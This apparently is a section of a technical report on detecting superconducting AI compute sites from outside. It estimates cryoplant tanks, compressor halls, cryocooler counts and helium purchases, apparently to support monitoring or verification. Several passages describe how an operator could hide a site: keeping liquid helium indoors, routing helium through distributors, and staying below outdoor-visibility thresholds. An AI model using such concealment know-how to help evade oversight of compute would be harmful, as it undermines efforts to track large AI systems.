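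The yard holds eleven tanks. ITER's *Last cryogenic tanks from Europe* (2017) lists six for helium gas, one for liquid helium, one each for liquid and gaseous nitrogen, and two quench tanks. In a quench, a superconducting magnet suddenly loses its superconductivity and releases its stored energy as heat, which boils the helium around it. The quench tanks catch that helium and are the longest in the yard, at 35 by 4.5 meters (ITER, 2016). Two nitrogen cold boxes also stand outdoors.

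ITER's gas tanks stand upright because space was short. According to ITER, each is 20 meters high and stores 380 cubic meters at 22 bar, so its diameter is roughly 5 meters. ITER's *First steps toward commissioning* describes a row of seven tanks for nitrogen and helium, presumably six for helium and one for gaseous nitrogen. An outside observer could not easily tell the nitrogen tank from the helium tanks.

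LCLS-II is closer to the medium case. It has two refrigerators of about 18 kilowatts each, which together draw 7.2 megawatts in normal operation, not counting the electricity used elsewhere to make their liquid nitrogen. Both fit in one building 75 meters long, 25 wide and about 11 high, with compressors at the two ends and cold boxes in the middle. *LCLS-II Helium Refrigeration System* (Fauve, 2023) lists the rest of the infrastructure as four cooling towers and a spare for about 10 megawatts of heat, two 15-kilovolt feeders and four transformers.

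The tank farm at LCLS-II is small for a plant with twice the cooling power of Point 18. It has six helium gas tanks of 114 cubic meters and two liquid nitrogen tanks of about 80 cubic meters, which hold enough nitrogen for six days. Two 10-cubic-meter liquid helium tanks are inside the building, so overhead images would not show them.

### Cooling power and cold volume

The compressors, their hall and the cooling towers grow with the refrigerator's cooling power, because removing more heat takes more helium flow and more electricity. The capacity of the gas tanks depends mainly on how much helium the site has to store when the equipment warms up or a magnet quenches. In the LHC, 60 percent of the helium is in the magnets, 35 percent is in the pipes that supply them, and only about 5 percent is in the refrigerators.

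A plant's storage capacity need not be proportional to its cooling power. The light source NSLS-II at Brookhaven National Laboratory has a refrigerator of only 890 watts, but *Upgrading the Helium Cryogenic Plant at NSLS II* lists three 30,000-gallon storage tanks and a fourth added later. LCLS-II has 40 times the cooling power and six tanks of the same size.

| Plant | Cooling power at 4.5 K | Helium gas tanks | Tank volume per kilowatt |
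|---|---|---|---|
| NSLS-II | 0.89 kW | 4 × 114 m³ | 510 m³ |
| LHC, Point 18 | 18 kW | 12 × 250 m³ | 170 m³ |
| LHC upgrade, each site | 14 kW | 2 × 250 m³ | 36 m³ |
| ITER | 75 kW | 6 × 380 m³ | 30 m³ |
| LCLS-II | 36 kW | 6 × 114 m³ | 19 m³ |

Tank volume per kilowatt varies by a factor of 27, partly because of local decisions. CERN spread its storage unevenly around the ring, depending on the space available and how easily helium could be delivered to each point. The LHC also stored only half its helium at first, because tanks for all of it would have cost about 20 million Swiss francs and taken up too much land.

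Building area varies less between plants. LCLS-II has about 260 square meters of building for each megawatt it normally draws, and ITER has about 150. LCLS-II's figure is higher partly because its building also contains standby compressors and its installed capacity is well above its normal use. With only two complete plants to compare, the true range is probably wider, but nothing suggests it is nearly as wide as the range for tanks.

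An analyst who inferred a large refrigerator from twelve large tanks could be badly wrong. The compressor hall and cooling towers are harder to recognize but give a better estimate of cooling power.

### The medium and large cases

These ratios give a rough size for the reference cases. Building area can be estimated from each case's fixed amount of electricity, because a hall's size depends mostly on compressor power. The number of cold boxes depends on the cold load, which is 20 to 45 kilowatts in the medium case and 80 to 180 kilowatts in the large one.

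The helium tanks have to be estimated separately because a computer differs from an accelerator. It has no magnets that store energy, so it would not need quench tanks, and switching off the chips would stop most of the heat. imec's shoe-box-sized stack would also have far less volume to fill with helium than an accelerator's magnets, although the vessel around it would be larger. At minimum, a site would need enough storage for the helium in its refrigerators. Barranco-Luque and Tavian's figures put that at about 600 kilograms for an 18-kilowatt plant, which would fit in one 250-cubic-meter tank with a capacity of about 800 kilograms. The ratio at the LHC upgrade sites is a more reasonable upper estimate than the one at Point 18, which stores helium for kilometers of magnets.

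| | Medium case (10 MW) | Large case (40 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Screw compressors | 8–17 | 30–67 |
| Cold boxes of 18–25 kW | 1–3 | 4–10 |
| Compressor and cold-box halls | 1,500–2,600 m² | 6,200–10,600 m² |
| Cooling-tower building | about 340 m² | about 1,400 m² |
| Helium gas tanks of 250 m³ | 1–7 | 4–26 |
| Land for the cryoplant | 0.3–0.4 hectares | 1.1–1.7 hectares |

The land figures include outdoor space in the same proportion as at ITER. They also include cooling towers, which ITER's 8,000 square meters leave out because its cryoplant uses the site's general heat-rejection system. They exclude the substation, roads and computer hall. A more generous layout could take up much more land. For a proposed successor to the LHC, the *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) allows 3.5 to 4 hectares for several surface sites with cryoplants, but that includes other accelerator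 equipment and green buffers.

The table keeps the assumption that all the electricity goes to refrigeration. If only half of it did, the cryoplant's halls and towers would be about half as large, although the site would still have to reject the rest of its heat. Cooling the memory to 77 K would affect the size of the halls less, because nitrogen refrigerators also need compressors and use part of the same electricity. The plant would, however, have more nitrogen cold boxes and fewer helium ones.

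That change could be large. At the upper estimate of 100 kilowatts of memory heat per stack, ITER's nitrogen refrigerators could serve only 13 stacks, fewer than the medium case has. Even if the real heat is much lower, large nitrogen equipment is as plausible a sign of a superconducting AI site as large helium equipment.

### What shows from above

Commercial satellites can take images in which one pixel covers half a meter or less. At half a meter per pixel, a CERN-type gas tank is about 56 pixels long and 7 wide, and a row of parallel white cylinders would be easy to spot and count. Upright tanks would be harder. One of ITER's would appear from directly above as a disc about 10 pixels across, but with the sun at 45 degrees it would cast a 20-meter shadow, which an analyst could use to calculate its height.

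An observer can recognize a tank without knowing what it contains. Propane depots use similar horizontal cylinders, and at ITER helium and nitrogen tanks stand in the same row. A liquid nitrogen tank narrows the possibilities a little, especially beside the finned vaporizers that turn the liquid back into gas, but hospitals and factories have those too. Outdoor cold boxes such as LCLS-II's are more informative because few sites need them, although factories that separate air into oxygen and nitrogen have similar tall insulated vessels.

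The outside of a compressor hall would reveal almost nothing about its purpose. ITER's building resembles a large warehouse, and CERN's newer halls are plain concrete. Cooling towers are easier to spot, and they need openings for air even inside a building, but many factories and data centers have them too. Image analysts could use the towers to estimate how much heat the site rejects, but not to tell whether any of it came from a helium refrigerator.

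An operator who wanted to avoid notice could hide most of the distinctive parts. ITER's liquid helium tank measures 25.5 by 3.8 meters and holds 20 tonnes, according to Fusion for Energy's *Europe delivers all of its cryogenic tanks to ITER*. That is as much as 25 of CERN's gas tanks hold, so storing helium as a liquid could reduce the tank yard, even in the large case, to one big vessel and a few gas tanks for buffering.

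A medium site could also keep its liquid helium indoors, as LCLS-II does with its two 10-cubic-meter tanks. These hold about 2.5 tonnes when full, more than the 0.7 to 1.5 tonnes in the medium case's refrigerators. The main obstacle is safety. If all the liquid escaped and warmed up, it would become about 15,000 cubic meters of gas, enough to displace most of the air in the LCLS-II building, so the operator would need strong ventilation and relief pipes to the outside. With the liquid indoors and one gas tank behind a wall, a satellite image would show a hall of about 2,000 square meters, some cooling towers and a transformer yard.

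## When packaged coolers can replace a central plant

Tank yards and compressor halls would help an observer identify a superconducting AI site only if the site needed a large cryoplant. It might not need one, since imec claims that commercial coolers the size of three server racks are enough for its smaller systems. These would fit in an ordinary computer room, so nothing unusual would stand outdoors. Whether the claim holds depends on how much heat such coolers can remove at 4 K.

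### How packaged coolers work

A packaged cryocooler is a small closed-cycle refrigerator sold as a unit. It consists of a compressor, a cold head that attaches to whatever needs cooling, and flexible hoses that carry helium between them. The helium stays in the loop, so the owner needs no regular helium deliveries. Hospitals use such coolers to keep MRI magnets cold. The two common types for cooling to 4 K are Gifford-McMahon coolers and pulse tubes. *Review of Refrigeration Methods* (Radebaugh, 2020) reports that manufacturers had sold more than 40,000 Gifford-McMahon coolers by 2015.

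In a Gifford-McMahon cooler, a valve alternately connects the cold head to the compressor's high-pressure and low-pressure lines, about once a second. The cold head contains a sliding plug, called a displacer, and a regenerator, a bed of metal mesh or small spheres that stores heat for half a cycle. High-pressure helium enters at the warm end, and the displacer pushes it to the cold end through the regenerator, which absorbs its heat. The valve then opens to low pressure, and the gas expands, cools and absorbs heat from the load. On its way out, the gas cools the regenerator for the next cycle.

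A pulse tube cooler uses a column of helium in a plain tube in place of a displacer. A narrow opening at the warm end connects the tube to a small reservoir. When the pressure rises, some of the heated gas flows into the reservoir and gives up its heat to the surroundings. When the pressure falls, the gas in the tube expands and cools, and gas returning from the reservoir pushes it past the cold end. Because a pulse tube has no cold moving parts, it vibrates less and runs longer between services than a cooler with a displacer.

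Both types waste most of their electricity. Radebaugh attributes much of the loss to the valves and estimates that coolers of less than 2 W reach under 1 percent of the Carnot limit. The pulse tube's design also prevents it from recovering work from the expanding gas. That loss is large at 80 K but only about 1.4 percent of the ideal at 4 K, so it explains little of the inefficiency there.

### What one unit delivers

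The most powerful pulse tube on the market removes 5 W at 4.2 K and draws 25 to 27 kW, according to Bluefors' *PT450 Pulse Tube Cryocooler*. It therefore needs 5,000 to 5,400 W of power per watt of cooling at 4.2 K, more than ten times the figure that imec assumes for its 1 kW load. The cooler also removes 65 W at 45 K, which could help with heat shields or memory. Counting both stages doubles the efficiency, but only to about 3 percent of the Carnot limit, because an ideal machine would need about as much work for the 45 K cooling as for the 4.2 K cooling.

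Larger units are not always more efficient. Bluefors' *PT405 Pulse Tube Cryocooler* lists 0.5 W of cooling for about 5 kilowatts, half the efficiency of the PT450. But the PT425 removes 2.7 W for 12 to 13 kilowatts, slightly better than the PT450 (Hao, Cosco and colleagues, 2022, *Development of High Cooling Capacity and High Efficiency 4.2 K Pulse Tube*). Gifford-McMahon coolers are more efficient and cheaper than pulse tubes (Green, 2015, *The Cost of Coolers for cooling Superconducting Devices at 4.2 K*), but they are smaller, and the largest in SHI Cryogenics' *RDE-418D4 4K Cryocooler Series* removes 2 W.

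These figures support imec's three-rack claim for machines of tens to hundreds of petaFLOPS. Imec projects that its largest system would give off 1 kW of heat for 20 exaFLOPS. At that ratio, a 100-petaFLOPS machine would give off 5 W at 4 K, which one PT450 could remove, and a 500-petaFLOPS machine would give off 25 W, which would take five. Each PT450 compressor takes up about 0.8 cubic meters, so five would fit in the space of three racks, but the cold heads and the vessel for the chips would need additional room.

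The energy saving would be much smaller than imec's projections suggest. In 2021, Herr and Herr assumed that cooling a 500-petaFLOPS machine would take 450 watts of electricity per watt of heat removed, and five PT450s would use more than ten times that much. Even so, the machine would use 125 to 135 kilowatts, about a fifth as much as 500 H100s with the same peak performance.

### One kilowatt from pulse tubes

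The three-rack claim does not hold for imec's 20-exaFLOPS system, the small reference case. Removing 1 kilowatt at 4.2 K would take 200 PT450 coolers and 5.0 to 5.4 megawatts, compared with imec's total of 500 kilowatts. The compressors alone would weigh 63 tonnes and fill the space of about 100 server racks. imec's three-rack and 500-kilowatt figures therefore describe different machines. A packaged cooler can't reach 500 W/W, and the refrigerators that can are bigger and sold in larger capacities.

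The PT450 runs for 40,000 hours between services, or about four and a half years, so with 200 of them a technician would have to service one about every eight days. Gifford-McMahon coolers would need more frequent service. SHI Cryogenics' *RDE-412D4 4K Cryocooler Series* gives a service interval of 10,000 hours for a 1.25 W model. At that interval, the 500 two-watt coolers needed for 1 kilowatt would require more than one service a day.

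The same calculation for all three reference cases gives:

| Case | Cold load | PT450 units | Electricity with PT450s | Electricity in the reference case | Services per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 kW | 200 | 5.0–5.4 MW | 0.5 MW | about 44 |
| Medium | 20–45 kW | 4,000–9,000 | 100–243 MW | 10 MW | 880–1,970 |
| Large | 80–180 kW | 16,000–36,000 | 400–972 MW | 40 MW | 3,500–7,900 |

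In the medium case, the coolers would use much less than the gigawatt used by the conventional site being replaced, but they would need power lines and heat rejection like those of a large AI data center. In the large case, most or nearly all of the power saving could disappear. The number of coolers at the upper end would also approach the 40,000 Gifford-McMahon units that the whole industry had sold by 2015.

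Bigger packaged coolers would shorten the equipment list, but they would have to be far more efficient to change the result. Hao (2023) reports that the compressor developed for the PT450 can drive several cold heads, which would reduce the number of compressors but not save much electricity. The strongest argument for many small units is reliability. If one of 200 failed, the site would lose half a percent of its cooling, whereas a site with a single refrigerator would need a spare to keep computing through a failure.

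### Mid-size helium refrigerators

Companies already sell refrigerators sized between packaged coolers and plants like the LHC's, using the same cycle as the large plants. Air Liquide's *HELIAL refrigerators* (2026) lists automatic models from 100 W to 1 kW at 4.5 K, and Linde Kryotechnik's *LR-Series* lists models from 100 W to 2.5 kW. Above that, customers order custom machines, which Air Liquide's *Tailored helium refrigerators* advertises at up to 25 kW.

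Radebaugh puts the efficiency of mid-size machines with turbines at about 12 percent of the Carnot limit, or 550 watts of input power per watt of cooling (W/W) at 4.5 K. Air Liquide's *Helium Liquefaction* allows a rough check. Its smallest standard liquefier uses 45 to 55 kilowatts to make 15 to 25 liters of liquid helium an hour without liquid nitrogen, and its largest uses 160 to 250 kilowatts to make 110 to 145. Liquefying warm helium gas takes more cooling than the liquid provides when it boils. *Economics of Large Helium Cryogenic Systems* (Claudet, Gayet and colleagues, 1999) reports that on CERN's 12-kilowatt refrigerators, liquefying one gram per second was equivalent to about 125 W of refrigeration. At that rate, the smallest liquefier needs 500 to 700 W/W and the largest 340 to 400.

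| Machine | Cooling near 4 K | Electricity | Specific power |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT405 pulse tube | 0.5 W | 4.5–5 kW | 9,000–10,000 W/W |
| PT425 pulse tube | 2.7 W | 12–13 kW | 4,400–4,800 W/W |
| PT450 pulse tube | 5 W | 25–27 kW | 5,000–5,400 W/W |
| Smallest standard liquefier | equivalent to 65–110 W | 45–55 kW | 500–700 W/W |
| Largest standard liquefier | equivalent to 480–630 W | 160–250 kW | 340–400 W/W |
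| One LHC refrigerator | 18 kW | 4.2 MW | about 230 W/W |

Efficiency improves by far the most between 5 W and about 100 W of cooling capacity, where turbines replace the valves and regenerators of packaged coolers. imec's figure of 500 W of input power per watt of cooling is realistic for a 1 kW refrigerator, and perhaps slightly cautious, although the liquefier figures include only compressor power. imec's small system would thus need a single mid-size catalog machine.

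### Where a central refrigerator becomes cheaper

The price of packaged coolers rises slowly with size. Green's fit to manufacturers' prices in 2015 is

cost in thousands of dollars = 40 × (watts at 4.2 K)^0.32

so a cooler twice as powerful costs only about 25 percent more. A 5 W unit would cost about $67,000, though Green's data predate the PT450. The economy of scale ends at the largest unit available. After that, doubling the cooling means doubling the number of coolers, and the price doubles too, apart from any discount for quantity.

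For larger machines, Green fitted a different curve in an earlier paper, *The Cost of Helium Refrigerators and Coolers for Superconducting Devices*, which covers refrigerators above 10 W. The formula, as a reader's question in Cold Facts' *Estimating cost for components of a helium plant* reproduces it, is

cost in millions of dollars = 2.6 × (kilowatts at 4.5 K)^0.63

in 2007 dollars. After inflation to 2015, a 1-kilowatt refrigerator would cost about $3 million, compared with $13 million for 200 pulse tubes. The two options cost the same at about 17 W, or three to four PT450s.

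The true break-even point is probably higher, because Green's formula covers the compressors, heat exchangers, turbines and a minimum of piping but leaves out storage tanks and transfer lines. If those doubled the price, the two options would cost the same to buy at about 110 W. The refrigerator would still be cheaper to run, because twenty PT450s would use about 450 kilowatts more than one small refrigerator with the same 100 W of cooling. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that difference would cost about $400,000 a year. By these estimates, a single refrigerator becomes the sensible choice somewhere between a few tens of watts and 100 W, or roughly 1 or 2 exaFLOPS at imec's projected heat output.

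The advantage of size continues above 1 kilowatt. Claudet and colleagues fitted the prices of CERN's own refrigerators with

cost in millions of 1998 Swiss francs = 2.2 × (kilowatts at 4.5 K)^0.6

By this formula, a 20-kilowatt refrigerator for the medium case would cost about 13 million francs, while eight 2.5-kilowatt refrigerators would cost about 30 million. The large refrigerator would also use roughly half as much electricity, assuming CERN's figure of 220 watts of electricity per watt of cooling. Contrary to common belief, Claudet and colleagues found that more efficient refrigerators were cheaper to build, because they need less helium flow and therefore smaller compressors, heat exchangers and cold boxes.

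Large machines also have an advantage in maintenance. At CERN, spare parts and mechanical work on the compressors cost about 5.5 percent of their purchase price each year. Haberstroh (2024) concludes in *Cryogenic Refrigeration Efficiency Over a Large Range of Temperature* that one large central plant is generally better than several small local ones.

### What quantum-computing sites have chosen

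Operators of quantum computers already face this choice, and their current machines use packaged coolers. *First Practical Experiences Integrating Quantum Computers with HPC Resources* (Mansfield, Echavarria and colleagues, 2025) describes the installation of a 20-qubit machine at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich. Its power use peaks at 30 kilowatts during cooldown, about as much as one PT450 draws. One cabinet of a conventional supercomputer can draw 140 kilowatts. The quantum computer is 4.5 meters long, 1.3 meters wide and 2.9 meters high, about the size of a row of server racks, and it came through the doors in crates.

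The installation needed no special power supply, and nothing in the account suggests new outdoor equipment. Its needs differed from those of the other computers in less visible ways. Its cooling water has to be between 15 and 25 °C, while many supercomputer racks accept water at 45 °C, and Mansfield and colleagues conclude that backup power and cooling are essential. An outsider who knew only the building and its electricity use would almost certainly not have noticed the machine.

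Larger quantum machines need more cooling at 4 K. *Integration and Resource Estimation of Cryoelectronics for Superconducting Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computers* lists cooling powers of 2 W for a standard Bluefors system, 24 W for IBM's Goldeneye and 200 W for Colossus, a platform at Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory. Five PT450 coolers could supply Goldeneye. Colossus would need 40, which would draw about a megawatt of electricity, so it is well above the size at which a central refrigerator costs less.

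Fermilab's quantum center is accordingly developing a cooling system based on a liquid-helium cryoplant for future quantum data centers, partly for energy efficiency, according to SQMS Center's *Large-Scale Cryogenics*. Fermilab already has suitable plants from its physics experiments, including one that provides 625 W at 4.5 K with two screw compressors, so the choice is easier for it than for a company without such plants. But Bluefors, which makes the PT450, is one of the center's partners in the project.

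### When equipment appears outdoors

A helium refrigerator may be hard to identify from outside a site. Two screw compressors and a cold box for 1 kilowatt of cooling fit in a machine room. Scaling down CERN's figures for the helium inside its refrigerators gives about 30 kilograms for a 1-kilowatt machine, which a 10-cubic-meter gas tank could hold at 20 bar. Such a tank could be a cylinder 5 meters long and 1.6 meters across, which would measure about 10 by 3 pixels in a satellite image with half-meter pixels. Many factories have similar tanks. The site would also need storage for the helium in the computer's own vessel, but no developer has published that amount.

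The outdoor signature becomes substantial at a cold load of 1 to 2.5 kilowatts, the upper limit of standard refrigerator catalogs, and should be clear at the medium case's 20 kilowatts. The change would be gradual because an operator could install several standard refrigerators side by side. At 500 watts of input power per watt of cooling, refrigerators serving the 20-kilowatt load would still need about 10 megawatts, along with large compressor rooms and equipment to reject the heat.

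This threshold corresponds to a large amount of computing. At imec's projected heat output, a 2.5-kilowatt refrigerator could cool hardware with a peak of 50 exaFLOPS, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Those H100s would need some 70 megawatts at a conventional site, while the superconducting site would use around 1.25 megawatts for its helium refrigeration. Satellite images could therefore miss the helium equipment of a site with as much computing power as a large AI data center.

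The threshold depends on how much heat the chips give off. Malavipathirana and Perumkunnil give a switching energy ten times imec's earlier value, at which the same refrigerator would serve only about 5 exaFLOPS. Operators may also buy more capacity than they need. Haberstroh warns against stacking safety factors, since three factors of 1.5 multiply to about 3.4. An operator who applied all three would cross the threshold with less than a third of the computing.

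Small superconducting machines would be below any such threshold. imec imagines compact servers close to their users, in factories, hospitals and city infrastructure. A few packaged coolers would be enough for each. Outside observers could not reliably distinguish such a building from one with ordinary air conditioning.

In larger systems, cooling for the memory could reveal the site before cooling for the processors does. The first stages of 200 PT450s would together remove only 13 kilowatts at 45 K, while the upper estimate of memory heat for one stack is 100 kilowatts. Removing the rest would require a nitrogen refrigerator or a steady supply of liquid nitrogen, even at a site whose helium equipment fits indoors.

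## Helium and liquid nitrogen: first fill, losses and deliveries

The operator of a helium refrigerator must buy the full helium inventory before the machine can run, and afterwards must replace whatever escapes. Whether an outsider could trace these purchases depends on their size and on how tight the helium market is. By contrast, a site can consume liquid nitrogen continuously, and its nitrogen deliveries could weigh thousands of times more than the helium it buys.

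### Inventory follows the volume kept cold

The LHC has twice the cooling power of LEP, the collider that occupied its tunnel until 2000, but fourteen times as much helium. *Cryogenics at CERN* (Passardi and Tavian, 2002) reports that LEP had four refrigerators of 18 kilowatts each and 9.6 tonnes of helium. CERN upgraded those four for the LHC and added four more of the same capacity. The LHC holds 135 tonnes of helium, according to *Cryogenics and the use of superfluid helium in high-energy particle accelerators (1980–2000)* (Lebrun, 2026).

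The difference comes from the volume CERN keeps cold. LEP's superconducting parts took up four straight stretches of the ring, with 2 kilometers of helium piping. The LHC has about 24 kilometers of cold magnets, and according to Barranco-Luque and Tavian, every meter needs 15 liters of superfluid helium to absorb sudden heat. Another 28 percent of the inventory is in one supply pipe beside the magnets. The pipe is 10 centimeters wide, but the helium in it is nearly as dense as liquid.

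Other plants show the same lack of proportion:

| Plant | Cooling power at 4.5 K | Helium inventory | Helium per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan Light Source | 0.47 kW | about 0.8 t | 1,700 kg |
| LHC | 144 kW | 130–135 t | 900 kg |
| ITER | 75 kW | 32 t | 430 kg |
| LEP | 72 kW | 9.6 t | 130 kg |
| LCLS-II | 36 kW | 4 t | 110 kg |

The LCLS-II figure comes from *Helium prices surge to record levels as shortage continues* (Physics Today, 2023). The figure for the Taiwan Light Source, a small synchrotron, is calculated from percentages in *Evaluation of Helium Loss for a Closed-loop Cryogenic System* (Hsiao, Chuang and colleagues, 2025). That plant has the least cooling power of the five and the most helium per kilowatt, because it keeps one cavity and five magnets in baths of liquid helium.

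A superconducting computer would probably be near the bottom of the table, since its chips give off a lot of heat in a small space. It would need at least the helium inside its refrigerators, which is about 33 kilograms per kilowatt at CERN's ratio. LEP's 130 kilograms per kilowatt is a reasonable upper figure. As a rough check, if each of imec's 1-kilowatt stacks sat in a 500-liter bath, which is generous for something the size of a shoe box, the bath would hold about 60 kilograms of helium. Adding the refrigerator's share gives a little under 100 kilograms per kilowatt.

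Inventories also tend to grow between the plan and the finished machine. Passardi and Tavian expected the LHC to need 96 tonnes of helium, about 30 percent less than it holds now. Delprat (2016), presenting for the LHC's cryogenics team, reported that the collider and its plants use 130 tonnes, and that CERN holds another 15 tonnes as a strategic stock and 5 tonnes that rotate through deliveries.

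### What escapes each year

The helium loop is closed, but seals, valves and joints leak. Before the LHC started, the head of CERN's cryogenics group expected it to lose about 25 percent of its helium a year (Johnston, 2007, *Let the cooling begin at the LHC*). He considered that an improvement, because some of CERN's earlier accelerators had lost their entire inventory within a year.

His forecast was accurate for the LHC's first run. *Cryogenic operational experience from the LHC physics run2 (2015–2018 inclusive)* (Brodzinski, Bradu and colleagues, 2020) reports average losses of 25 percent a year in that run and 11 percent, or about 14 tonnes, a year in the second. By 2018 the steady leakage had fallen to 800 kilograms a month, or 3 kilograms a day for each running plant. One LHC refrigerator circulates nearly 140 tonnes of helium a day, so it loses about one part in 46,000 of that flow.

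CERN reduced its losses by checking the storage tanks for leaks and by searching for escaped helium in the ventilation of its buildings and tunnel. When the collider stops at the end of the year, CERN now also drains the liquid from all eight sectors, keeps the magnets at 20 K and sends part of the helium to outside companies. Delprat's winter plan put at least 20 tonnes, or four or more truckloads, in external storage. Lebrun describes "virtual storage" contracts under which gas companies take helium back, sell it to others and supply the same amount when CERN needs it. A site that has to warm up its equipment can therefore have tankers carrying helium both in and out.

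According to Delprat's figures, CERN received five trailers carrying a total of 21.4 tonnes of helium in seven and a half months between March and October 2016, or about one trailer every six or seven weeks. Over the same period it lost 13.4 tonnes to steady leakage and 1.9 tonnes in accidents. Another 6.5 tonnes, nearly a third of what CERN bought for the LHC's stock, went to experiments and test facilities on the same site.

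Small plants can lose about as small a share of their helium as the LHC does. Hsiao and colleagues tracked the Taiwanese plant for five weeks and found negligible losses for the first half of the period, then about 0.28 kilograms a day, which would come to 13 percent of the inventory over a year. The daily readings vary by as much as 1 percent because the weather changes the temperature of the outdoor tanks, so even the operators need about a week to recognize a leak of this size.

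A computer might lose a larger share of its helium than the LHC does. The head of CERN's cryogenics group attributed the LHC's low expected losses to how little of its helium moves: two thirds sits still in the magnets, and only the rest flows through compressors and valves, where most leaks occur. In a compact computer, most of the helium would flow. CERN's loss rate of 3 kilograms a day per 18-kilowatt plant may therefore predict such a site's losses better than a percentage of its inventory does.

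### Fill and top-up for the reference cases

The ranges below combine these figures. For the first fill, the lower figure counts only the helium in the refrigerators and the upper figure uses LEP's ratio, except in the small case, where the upper figure is the Taiwanese plant's inventory. For the yearly top-up, the lower figure is 11 percent of the smallest inventory and the upper figure is 3 kilograms a day for every 18 kilowatts of cooling, except in the small case, where the upper figure again comes from the Taiwanese measurements.

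| Case | Cold load | First fill | Yearly top-up | Liquid containers of 4 t for the first fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 kW | 0.03–0.8 t | up to 0.1 t | less than one |
| Medium | 20–45 kW | 0.7–6 t | 0.1–2.7 t | one or two |
| Large | 80–180 kW | 2.7–24 t | 0.3–11 t | one to six |

An operator who wanted a reserve proportional to CERN's would add 10 to 15 percent. An accident could release much more, since a computer's helium might be held in a few vessels, and a failed vacuum jacket or a long power cut could vent a large part of it. The site would then have to repeat part of its first fill.

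Helium top-up deliveries to medium sites would be hard to tell from deliveries to ordinary users. Before a shortage in 2022, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory received 2,400 liters of liquid helium a month for its magnets, according to Physics Today. That is about 3.6 tonnes a year, more than the highest top-up estimate for the medium case. The first fill is therefore the purchase worth looking for.

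### Ten tonnes in the world market

The US Geological Survey's yearly summary (Goodin, *Helium and Rare Gases*) puts world helium production in 2025 at 190 million cubic meters, or about 32,000 tonnes by the survey's conversion factor. The United States produced 81 million cubic meters, Qatar 63 million, Russia 18 million, Algeria 11 million, Canada 6 million, and China and Poland 3 million each.

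A purchase of 10 tonnes, near the middle of the range for the large case, is 0.03 percent of annual world output, or less than three hours of production. Goodin estimates that 17 percent of US helium goes to chips, optical fiber and controlled atmospheres, and 15 percent to MRI scanners. The US consumes 51 million cubic meters a year, so the first group uses about 1,500 tonnes and MRI scanners about 1,300. Ten tonnes would last either of them less than three days.

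Chip factories account for an estimated 10 to 15 percent of world helium demand (Krugel, 2026, *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate*). If demand roughly matches output, that is 9 to 13 tonnes a day, so the 10-tonne purchase would equal about a day's use by the world's chipmakers. A conventional MRI magnet typically holds 1,500 to 2,000 liters of liquid helium, so 10 tonnes, or 80,000 liters, would fill 40 to 55 scanners.

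The cost of the helium would not attract attention either, because it is small compared with the cost of a data center. Goodin gives a base price of about $12 per cubic meter in 2025, before surcharges, so 10 tonnes would cost about $700,000. Small buyers pay much more. University laboratories told Physics Today in 2023 that they paid around $30 to $45 a liter, or $2.4 to $3.6 million for 10 tonnes.

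### How the helium arrives

The LHC received its first fill of helium in stages. Johnston reports that by November 2007 CERN had about half of the 120 tonnes it then planned to use. It had signed contracts with Air Products and the Messer Group for the rest, with two more suppliers on standby. CERN had only a handful of companies to choose from, even for an order of that size.

ITER is a better example for a computer site, because its 32 tonnes of helium are not far above the upper estimate for the large case. ITER began filling its plant in November 2021 with one tube trailer a week. These trucks carry compressed gas in long steel cylinders, and each load was about 750 kilograms, or 4,600 cubic meters at normal pressure. For the later stages, ITER planned to use liquid helium in cryogenic containers that hold 4 tonnes each. Eight of these containers could deliver the full inventory, which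 would have taken 43 weeks by tube trailer alone. All the helium came from Qatar.

Before the first delivery, ITER's engineers had to pump the air out of every tank and pipe. The helium from the trailers contained no more than 2 parts per million of impurities, and the plant must stay below 10 because impurities freeze in the cold box. Operators therefore fill a plant shortly before it starts up, so repeated tanker deliveries to a new building would suggest that its cryogenic system was about to run for the first time.

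Heat slowly leaks into a liquid helium container, warming the liquid and raising the pressure until the container has to vent. Algérie360's *Recomposition du marché mondial de l'hélium* gives a holding time of 35 to 40 days, and the industry often quotes about 45. A shipment from Qatar to Europe or East Asia spends much of that time at sea, so suppliers plan each trip closely and need the container back quickly. The containers are also scarce. One US company, Gardner Cryogenics, makes most of them, according to Physics Today, and the United States restricts their export.

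An investigator could in principle track the small fleet of special containers that carries helium from the gas fields, but often only as far as a distributor's depot, where workers transfer the liquid into smaller vessels or compress it into tube trailers. The fill for the medium case would need one to eight tube trailers, which the distributor could spread over months. The import records would name the distributor instead of the site. Outside the site, only the distributor, the truck drivers and anyone who happened to watch the gate would know where the helium went.

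### Buying during the 2026 shortage

The helium market changed abruptly in 2026. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February, and Iranian attacks damaged Qatar's gas infrastructure, which had produced about a third of the world's helium. Krugel reports estimates that repairs could take three to five years. Few ships have been able to leave the Persian Gulf since the war began, and an analyst Krugel interviewed doubted that Qatar would fully restart before it considered the Strait of Hormuz safe. Russia also restricted its helium exports to meet military needs.

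China followed with a temporary export ban on July 10 (Hsiao, *China's temporary helium export ban*, 2026). In October, US companies were struggling to find supplies (CBS News, *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling*, 2026), and the US Energy Department designated helium a critical material (Global News, *Helium designated a critical material in the U.S. amid global supply risk*, 2026). In early November, about 30 percent of the world's supply remained cut off (Marketplace, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026).

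The size of the gap is uncertain because the market had a surplus before the war. Algérie360, citing the energy research group Attaqa, gives an effective capacity of 206.7 million cubic meters a year and demand of 175.6 million. Without 30 percent of that capacity, the rest of the world would fall about 31 million cubic meters (some 5,000 tonnes) a year short, even if every other plant ran at full capacity. Ten tonnes would be 0.2 percent of the gap, so a new site's purchase still wouldn't affect prices or supplies enough for an outsider to measure.

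Normally, a distributor has helium to spare and little reason to care what a new customer does with it. During a shortage, it has to decide which customers get less, and it usually favors those with long contracts. In the 2022 shortage, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's supplier cut its deliveries from 2,400 to 962 liters a month, and the laboratory shut down five instruments. Texas A&M University, a large user with good contracts, got enough to continue, even though its suppliers were rationing too.

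A new customer who asked for several tonnes of helium in late 2026 would have no purchase history to support the request. The supplier would want to know what the helium was for and how long the customer would need it, and the answer could reach other customers who had received less than they ordered. Sales staff would probably remember the request, but their knowledge would stay within a few companies, and a government would have to ask them for it. Helium's designation as a critical material does not change this, since such designations mainly direct public money toward new supply and don't create a register of buyers.

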